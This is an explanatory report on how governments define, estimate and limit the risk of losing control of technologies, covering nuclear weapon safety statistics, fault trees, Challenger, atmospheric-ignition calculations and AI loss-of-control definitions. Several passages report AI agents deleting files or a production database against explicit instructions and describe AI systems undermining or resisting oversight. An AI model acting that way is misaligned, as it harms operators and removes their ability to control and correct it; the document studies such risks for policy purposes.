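# How governments estimate and limit the risk of losing control of technologies they develop

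## What does it mean for a government to lose control of its own technology?

Governments develop technologies that can do great harm if the people responsible for them lose control of them. Defence ministries, security agencies and regulators try to estimate how likely that is, and they use design rules, tests, barriers and oversight to keep the chance low. Loss of control can take many forms. A nuclear warhead can detonate when the bomber carrying it crashes. A pathogen can escape from the state laboratory that keeps it for research. An air-defence weapon that selects its own targets can fire on a friendly aircraft. An AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can delete files that its operators told it to leave alone.

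In the broad sense, a government loses control of a technology when it acts or spreads, or someone uses it, in a way its operators did not authorise and cannot promptly stop. Pathogens, weapons and AI agents have all gone wrong in roughly this way, though no warhead has yet produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Official documents seldom use "loss of control" so broadly, and their definitions differ. This is a practical problem because nobody can estimate the risk of losing control without first deciding which events count.

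### How governments come to have such systems

Governments develop some technologies in their own laboratories and hire companies to build others. Some of the most dangerous systems come from state laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design US nuclear warheads, and military and public-health laboratories keep the pathogens they study. People who assess the risk there can ask the designers. Contractors build most other weapons to a ministry's requirements, and the ministry learns as much about how a system works internally as the contract requires the company to disclose.

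Adapting a commercial AI model is the newest route. The glossary to *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model as a computer program, often produced automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the same model may draft a report, write software and interpret a photograph. A company trains the model for the general market, and a government agency then connects it to the agency's data and tools and uses it for a specific task.

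The agency thereby takes on a model that even the company does not fully understand. Developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave after training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second International AI Safety Report. The agency does decide where the model is used and what it can access and do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort these choices into deployment context (the use and its setting), affordances (the resources the system can reach, such as an internet connection) and permissions (the actions it is authorised to take).

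Those choices matter most for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can take actions that directly affect the systems they connect to. If an agent with permission to write to a database misreads an instruction, it may destroy the database, whereas a chatbot that made the same mistake would give a bad answer.

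### One phrase, many meanings

Stix and colleagues found no usable definition of "loss of control" in older safety-critical industries. In defence documents alone, the term can refer to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, lost or stolen information, mishaps in air combat, or interference with command and control. In the nuclear field, it covers both a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and a missing radioactive source. An aviation authority may use it to mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path.

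Loss of control can have a narrow meaning in military policy, as in Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), both the 2012 and 2023 versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In the 2012 version, the US Department of Defense told designers to guard against unintended engagements and, separately, against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A weapon firing on the wrong target by itself therefore counted as an unintended engagement, while loss of control meant that somebody else had taken control of the weapon. The corresponding passage in the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

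A government can keep control of an autonomous weapon in either sense. The Department of Defense asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon that picks its own target can meet that standard. A 2026 article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that officials and critics routinely treat several distinct classes of weapon as one.

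AI policy has two leading definitions of loss of control, and they cover different events. The first International AI Safety Report, of 2025, counted a scenario only if general-purpose AI systems came to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left unclear whether a scenario counts if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. Bengio and colleagues settled this in the 2026 edition by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2026 Singapore Consensus still uses the older wording.

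The other definition comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues test both definitions on a real incident, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers the incident, since the user could not reliably direct the system. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not, since people regained control easily.

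Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading. The Code deals with "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be capable of spreading at scale, and the loss of one database meets neither condition. This is a convincing interpretation of the Code, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide which incidents to record. Stix and colleagues partly concede this when they allow that small failures may give early warning of large ones. An agency that records the deleted database as a "reliability" problem may never connect it with later, similar incidents.

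The definitions also differ on whose control is at stake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) refers to the operator's control instead. When a government adapts a commercial model, the developer and the operator are different parties. The company may still be able to correct the model in principle while the ministry using it cannot stop what it is doing at that moment.

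Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to depend on AI for decisions until they are in control only in name. They concentrate on active loss, while the Singapore Consensus covers both.

Legal duties depend on these distinctions. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must identify and report. According to the European Commission, the EU Code's safety and security chapter, unlike the Code's other chapters, concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter places no duty on a defence ministry that uses such a model, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

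### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues divided loss of control into degrees rather than choosing between definitions. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, both by stopping the system from doing anything further and by halting the process it has already set off. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

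Three degrees follow.

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage. That figure is the $1 billion at which the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, with an adjustment for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
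- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues built the scheme for AI, but it can take the four opening cases too.

| Case | Severity | Persistence | Likely degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead detonates in a crash | Very high | Low once the explosion is over, though fallout remains | Bounded |
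| Pathogen leaves a laboratory | One infection, or a pandemic | High if it passes easily between people | Deviation or bounded |
| Weapon engages the wrong target | One vehicle, or a full airliner | Low if the crew can switch it off | Mostly deviation |
| AI agent acts outside its task | A lost file, or a failed power grid | Low if operators can revoke its access, high if it resists | Deviation today; the scenarios in the literature are bounded or strict |

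A nuclear detonation does not fit the definition perfectly. Nobody can interrupt it, but it is mostly over within a second, so its persistence is either total or close to nil depending on which part of the definition one applies. Uuk and colleagues summarise the bounded degree of loss of control as high severity with low persistence. This summary suits a warhead better than the original wording, which requires something difficult to contain.

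The wrong-target case shows a weakness in the dollar threshold. At $10 million per life, a round figure near those that US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the $1.4 billion threshold equals 140 deaths. A missile that kills the two crew of a friendly jet would therefore count as a deviation, the degree for "some harm or inconvenience".

The graph behind the scheme is also weaker evidence than it looks. Stix and colleagues could not put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the 12 points cannot show that severity and persistence are distinct. The absence of any scenario below the threshold also proves little about what the term should mean, because people who write about future AI disasters have little reason to describe small ones. The two axes are still worth keeping because they separate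 severity from persistence, which the word "catastrophic" combines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* describes a case that the three degrees miss, in which an irreversible loss of control does not kill everyone but could leave humanity permanently marginal.

### Risk, estimates and bounds

Severity and persistence describe how bad an event would be, and risk combines severity with probability. Tegmark and colleagues state the aim of risk assessment in terms of severity and probability. Under the EU Code, companies should gauge both before they decide whether a risk is acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

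The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × size of loss

A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $1 billion accident and a one-in-a-million chance per year of a $1 trillion accident both give an expected loss of $1 million a year. Few finance ministers would treat the two as equal, since a state can absorb the smaller loss but might not survive the larger one. Reporting the probability and the severity side by side is safer than reporting only the expected loss. Bengio and colleagues do this without numbers when they call loss of control of AI a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

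Some official-looking grades of loss of control are not probabilities. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of AI behaviour and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to grade the strength and direction of the evidence, not to mean "unlikely". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. These levels describe how far a loss of control has gone. A grade is a risk estimate only if it is tied to a harmful event and to a period or a number of uses.

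An estimate is an analyst's best judgement of a probability, whereas an upper bound is a value that the true probability is argued not to exceed, at a stated level of confidence. Suppose engineers show with 95% confidence that a weapon's chance of firing by accident is below one in 10,000 per year. That bound is correct whether the true chance is one in 20,000 or one in a billion. The 95% means that the engineers' method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty.

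An official needs the upper bound on a system's risk to check whether it meets a safety limit. A best guess of one in a million is not enough if the evidence is also consistent with one in a hundred. But bounds can mislead when used to compare systems, because they depend partly on how much each system has been tested. A barely tested weapon with a bound of one in 1,000 may be safer than a weapon with a bound of one in 10,000 after long trials. Neither best guesses nor bounds account for model error, the possibility that the reasoning behind them is wrong, because a bound's 95% confidence level covers only chance variation in the data.

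Then there is the unit. Take a chance of one in a million per weapon per year, and a programme that keeps 4,000 weapons for 25 years. That makes 100,000 weapon-years. If *p* is the chance in one weapon-year and *n* the number of weapon-years, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − (0.999999)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly one in ten over the life of the programme. "One in a million" and "one in ten" describe the same arsenal. The formula assumes that accidents in different weapons are independent, and a common-cause failure, such as a design flaw that every weapon shares, breaks the assumption by making accidents arrive together.

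To compare a chance per crash with an annual figure, an analyst must first multiply it by the expected number of crashes per year. For software, the natural unit is often a single use. If a software agent strays from its task once in 100,000 tasks, an agency that runs a million tasks a day should expect ten such events each day.

Some losses of control are hard to measure in any unit because they have no clear date. Analysts can count detonations, which happen at a definite time, but Stix and colleagues warn that with AI it may be hard to identify the moment at which people lost control, especially in advance. If officials rely on a system a little more each year until they cannot in practice overrule it, no single day marks the loss of control. "Probability per year" then has no meaning until somebody fixes a criterion, such as the first failed attempt to shut the system down.

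## Can the chance of an accident that has never happened be calculated?

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's house fires by the number of houses. The same calculation for accidental nuclear explosions gives zero, because there has never been one, but nobody responsible for the weapons believes the chance is zero. Analysts who need a number can instead count the times an accident could have happened but didn't, model the chain of failures that would lead to one, or argue from physics that it cannot happen. Governments have relied on all three methods.

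### Counting the record

A clean record carries some information. Suppose a system has come through *n* independent trials without a failure, and each trial had the same unknown chance *p* of going wrong. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. To get a 95% upper bound, an analyst looks for the value of *p* at which so good a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

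(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean trials therefore support a bound of 3%, and a thousand support a bound of 0.3%.

The US Department of Defense has acknowledged 32 accidents with its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. From this count alone, the statistical "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that the chance of an accident ending in a nuclear explosion is at most about 3/32, or 9%. To show by counting alone that the chance is below one in a million, the United States would need about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

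The evidence does not support even the 9% bound, because the 32 accidents involved weapons of different designs. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of US warheads, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that crews of early weapons kept the nuclear material apart from the bomb until shortly before use. A bomb without this material cannot produce a nuclear explosion however hard it hits the ground, so accidents involving such bombs provide no evidence about the later "sealed pit" weapons, which have the material permanently inside. If only 12 of the 32 accidents had involved a complete weapon (an invented figure, to show the effect), the bound would rise to 22%.

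It is also unclear what counts as a trial. Several bombers crashed with two or four bombs aboard. Counting bombs instead of crashes increases *n* and lowers the bound, but bombs in the same wreck go through the same fire, so they are not independent. The next accident may also differ from the previous ones. According to Weaver, a safety group at Sandia concluded in the late 1960s that there had been too few accidents to support any statistically significant conclusion, and that the range of possible accidents was too vast for past outcomes to predict future ones.

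Near misses improve the estimate a little because they provide evidence about the steps that lead to an accident, which happen more often than the accident. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or activated, and a single switch prevented the explosion. If each mechanism had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a crash, independently of the others, three or more would fail together in about one crash in 270, and the chance of this happening at least once in 32 accidents would be about one in nine. Goldsboro is therefore a reason to suspect, though not proof, that the mechanisms failed more often than that or tended to fail together. Counting only explosions leaves out this evidence because it treats Goldsboro the same as any other accident without an explosion.

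Officials have often treated each near miss as proof that the safeguards work. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

The list of near misses is also incomplete. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine commander reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo for launch, and another officer talked the commander out of it. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls this perhaps the most serious incident of the Cold War and notes that it came to light only in 2002. An analyst counting near misses in 1990 would have left it out.

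### Modelling the chain of events

When there are too few past accidents to calculate a rate, analysts can break the accident down into smaller failures that happen more often. Switch failures and crew mistakes, for example, are common enough to measure, and analysts can combine their rates to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, describes the method's two main diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree.

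A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and their chances multiply if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures of which any one is enough, and their chances roughly add if they are small.

Take a bomber that crashes with a nuclear bomb aboard, and let the accident be a firing signal that reaches the detonators. All the numbers here are invented. The signal needs three things:

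- stray current in the arming circuit (1 crash in 10)
- a closed arming switch, either because the crew left it closed (1 in 1,000) or because the impact forced it shut (9 in 1,000)
- a sensor that mistakes the crash for a real bombing run (1 in 10)

The chance of a firing signal in a crash is then

0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009) × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. No single safeguard here is better than 99% reliable, and together they seem to give 99.99%. This is the attraction of the method, and also its main danger, because the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in one crash in 1,000 a fire melts the wiring, and current bypasses the switch and the sensor together. The chance of a firing signal becomes 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, eleven times higher. One common-cause failure now accounts for nine-tenths of the risk, and an analyst who had not thought of the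 fire would have missed it.

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event through everything that might follow. Each branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. If a crash with a bomb aboard has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and the bomb's conventional explosive goes off in one crash in five, the tree has three outcomes:

| After the crash | Calculation | Chance per year |
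|---|---|---|
| A firing signal causes a nuclear explosion | 0.05 × 0.0011 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| No signal, but the conventional explosive goes off and scatters plutonium | 0.05 × 0.9989 × 0.2 | About 1 in 100 |
| No signal and no explosion | 0.05 × 0.9989 × 0.8 | About 1 in 25 |

Analysts got the 0.0011 from the fault tree, then used the event tree to convert it into an annual figure and list it alongside the less severe outcomes. Real trees may have thousands of entries, and event trees grow especially fast because they include successes as well as failures. Modern versions also allow for human error and parts that wear out. The National Academies point out that more knowledge can make the final figure less certain, for instance when analysts discover a new way for the system to fail.

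The method's first major test in the nuclear field was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used fault trees and event trees to estimate how often a nuclear power reactor's core would melt, which had not yet happened at a large commercial plant of the kind it examined. Its central estimate was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one meltdown every 200 years on average for a fleet of 100 reactors. The study's summary also compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

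Critics objected that the analysts had understated their uncertainty. The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and in 1978 the group agreed with much of the criticism. It could not tell whether the figures were too high or too low, but it was sure that the stated margins of error were too narrow. It also thought fault trees and event trees were a sound way to study reactors and wanted the Commission to use them more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

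Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's central estimate implied at most a 2% chance of a meltdown anywhere in the United States within four years of publication. One accident cannot show that the estimate was wrong, but it makes the estimate look optimistic. The study did better on the causes. It had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

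The space shuttle allows a clearer comparison, because two groups within NASA estimated the same risk and the shuttle then flew often enough to test their estimates. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the engineers Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in 1986. The 24 earlier flights had all returned, so the rule above gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of loss per flight. That record was consistent with either estimate, so anyone choosing between them before the accident had to look at the reasoning behind each.

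By the time the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about one loss every 68 missions. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. NASA changed the shuttle after *Challenger*, so the flights were not identical trials, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the managers' figure credible.

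The engineers had the advantage of knowing the hardware. Six months before the accident, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophic failure of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Each joint had a backup ring, but cold stiffens both rings at once, which is a common-cause failure like the melted wiring in the invented bomber. Price fairly puts most of the blame on managers who overruled their own experts. But a figure of 1 in 100,000 also made the experts easier to overrule, because an accident expected once in 270 years of daily flights hardly seems to justify a delay.

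### Arguing from physics

Some possible accidents have never happened and don't depend on parts whose failure rates can be measured. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to a few colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to cross the country to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another of the group, did the calculation and found ignition incredibly unlikely, as he later told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe had found unjustified assumptions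 in Teller's work.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast hot air gains energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy as its electrons emit X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that collided would react.

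Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). If a bomb were large enough to heat a big volume of air to the dangerous temperature, electrons would also cool the air by passing energy to light.

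LA-602 makes a strong argument and states its limits on the last page. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge to supply that basis. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumed, so the real margin of safety was wider. Wiescher and Langanke also mention a reaction that even this careful report left out: neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The omission did not affect the report's conclusion, because this reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

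The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Compton, not from LA-602. The novelist Pearl Buck published the interview in *The American Weekly* in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Compton told Buck that the project would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

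Nobody has found such a calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no estimate of the risk in LA-602, nor anything from which to derive one. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the three-in-a-million figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he would surely have corrected a false story that he had knowingly put the planet at risk. That seems the likelier account, as Compton lived until 1962 and had time to object. On either account, the figure has no basis in physics and is evidence only of how much risk Compton was prepared to accept.

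People have nonetheless continued to quote the figure. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as if it were the estimated risk. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe, meanwhile, became more certain that ignition would not happen. Soon after the war, *Time* reported, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". In his reply to Dudley, he said that it was not a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible".

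Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but eight years after LA-602, Los Alamos physicists badly underestimated the yield of a bomb. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test, held in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had treated the heavier one, lithium-7, as inert. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fed the fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

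Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to show that an argument can fail even when the people making it understand the underlying theory. The bomb's designers knew their nuclear physics but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model. They were aiming at a best guess, whereas the LA-602 analysts exaggerated every danger they considered. Exaggerating gives an analysis a wide margin, which can absorb many errors, but it cannot account for a danger the analysts have left out. If the Bravo designers had doubled every reaction rate in their model, lithium-7 would still have added nothing to the predicted yield.

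In 1999, as the US government's Brookhaven laboratory prepared to start a particle collider, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group derived upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life, ranging from one in 100,000 down to two in 100 billion depending on its assumptions about strangelets.

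In an earlier version of their paper, the same physicists had written that a bound of about one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. Kent objected that with six billion people alive, even a bound of one in 100,000 allows for an expected 60,000 deaths, and the group withdrew the remark. Kent understood that the government had by then authorised the collider partly because of the original version. Five years after the collider began operating, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper flaw that no expert had noticed. If planets in our universe were often destroyed in this way, only people on the surviving planets would be there to see an intact Moon, so the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument and got a bound of less than one in a trillion per year, and the collider turned out to be safe.

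### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The chance that matters to everybody else is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The second half of the formula is the model error. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw and that, where there is a flaw, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. Then

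P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The true figure is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change P(X). An independent check of the argument would do more good.

Ord and colleagues think one flawed argument in 1,000 is, if anything, an optimistic guess. They cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also divide an argument into theory, model and calculation, each of which can fail. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. For calculation, they cite hospitals, where staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong although lives depend on the sums. One of the collider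 papers had about 30 steps, and at one error per 10,000 steps, the chance that it contained a mistake would be 0.3%.

The weak point is the other unknown, P(X|not A), which is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that there is usually very little basis for choosing a value, and the answer depends heavily on it. If that chance were only one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the estimated risk in the example. A flaw in a safety argument does not by itself make a disaster possible, as Tegmark and Bostrom's repair of the collider argument shows. A record without accidents can sometimes help, because it limits P(X) whether or not the argument is sound, but the limit is seldom tight enough. For nuclear weapon accidents, the limit is the 9% given at the start of this section.

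Allowing for error in a very small risk estimate nearly always raises it, because an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that the true risk might just as well be lower than the estimate, but only for ordinary risks. If a report gives a chance of 10%, for example, allowing for error might raise or lower it slightly.

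Another objection is that every argument is open to some doubt, so the formula would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. Part of the answer is that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and refusing to drop it is as likely to cause disaster as dropping it. Where there is a plausible mechanism, a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists did something like this when they considered whether the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle collider near Geneva, could produce a dangerous black hole. They argued that such black holes would decay at once. In case that was wrong, they added that stable black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

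The formula can be applied to the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe's claim that this was "simply impossible" amounts to P(X|A) = 0, meaning that ignition has no chance of happening if the argument against it is sound. A real risk remains if the argument could be flawed. By the time Bethe wrote, the Oak Ridge measurements and many large bomb tests had left little reason to suspect a flaw. In July 1945, before the first test, physicists had no such measurements and relied on calculations by a few colleagues. Their conclusion was right, but they had less reason to be sure of it than Bethe later suggested.

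### What an unreliable number is good for

Defenders of these estimates usually say that nobody should take the final figure literally, but that the work of producing it is still useful. A National Academies study takes roughly this position on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Both are so rare that there is little direct evidence of how likely they are, and its committee doubted that a single overall figure would be much use for policy. The committee saw more value in smaller questions, such as how likely a given radiation detector at a border crossing is to detect a given source, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often.

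Breaking a risk into parts also shows which parts analysts know least about. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, told the committee that it splits the chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb into the chances of acquiring nuclear material, processing it, building the device and using it. Analysts are surer of some of these estimates than others, so the agency can focus on the least certain one.

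The National Academies conclude that relative risk may be more useful than absolute risk for choosing between options, and easier to explain to the people who decide. In the example of the invented bomber, making the sensor ten times more reliable would cut the chance of a firing signal from 0.0011 to 0.00101, a reduction of 8%. Protecting the wiring from fire would cut it to 0.0001, a reduction of 91%. An engineer with money for one improvement should protect the wiring, even if the figure for the fire were five times too high.

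But the National Academies themselves note that analysts generally have to start from an absolute risk to compute a relative one. An error that affects every option equally doesn't change the ranking, but other errors can reverse it. If each of the bomber's three safeguards were three times more likely to fail than the analyst believed, the sensor would become the better investment. Rankings also leave out any failure that analysts didn't include in the tree.

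Some decisions also require an estimate of the absolute risk. In 1945 Compton and Oppenheimer had to decide whether the chance of igniting the atmosphere was small enough to test a bomb at all. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) makes a similar point about disarmament and about keeping missiles ready for immediate launch. These policies reduce some risks and increase others, so a government needs some idea of how large each risk is to choose well.

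For such cases, the electrical engineer Martin Hellman has proposed estimating a rough range. The analyst starts with two figures that are clearly wrong. A 1% chance of nuclear war per day is too high, since nobody would expect to survive the year, and one in a million per year is too low. The analyst then moves each figure towards the other by a factor of ten at a time, stopping when it is no longer obviously wrong. Hellman's answer is about 1% per year, give or take a factor of ten. The National Academies think the method deserves more study but caution that few people have tested it. It relies on the judgement of whoever applies it, and its range is wide. But a range of 0.1% to 10% per year is informative, because even the low end amounts to a chance of nearly one in ten over a century.

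## How did nuclear weapon designers set a one-in-a-million limit, and can they show it is met?

After estimating a risk, a government must still decide how much of it to allow. The US armed forces faced this decision in the mid-1950s, when the designers of new bombs needed a limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The military based its first limit on the risks of floods, tornadoes and earthquakes.

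### A limit borrowed from natural disasters

In 1955 an Army office at Fort Bliss, Texas, studied the major US catastrophes of the previous 50 years. Its analysts matched each one to a nuclear explosion that would have done similar harm in deaths and property damage, and plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. The country had survived these disasters, so they inferred that it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. They proposed about a tenth of that rate for peacetime.

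No public copy of the Army's study seems to exist. Its proposals survive in a secret report that followed two years later, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). People often call this the Sandia report, but a military office at Sandia Base in Albuquerque wrote it, not the Sandia laboratory. These are the Army's peacetime limits, with yields in kilotons or megatons of TNT:

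| Yield of the weapon | Accidental explosions allowed per year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | One in 100,000 years |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | One in 20,000 years |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | One in 3,300 years |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | One in 500 years |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | One in 125 years |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | One in 20 years |

The rows add up to 0.06 a year, so the Army was prepared to accept an accidental nuclear explosion of some size about once every 17 years.

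In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman worked out how the rows relate. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as its yield to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 times the area. The allowed frequency falls by about the same factor from row to row. Hellman then checked the top row against natural disasters, which kill about 500 Americans a year. An explosion that happens once in 100,000 years would match that toll only if it killed 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. Hellman called this figure ridiculous and suspected sloppy work.

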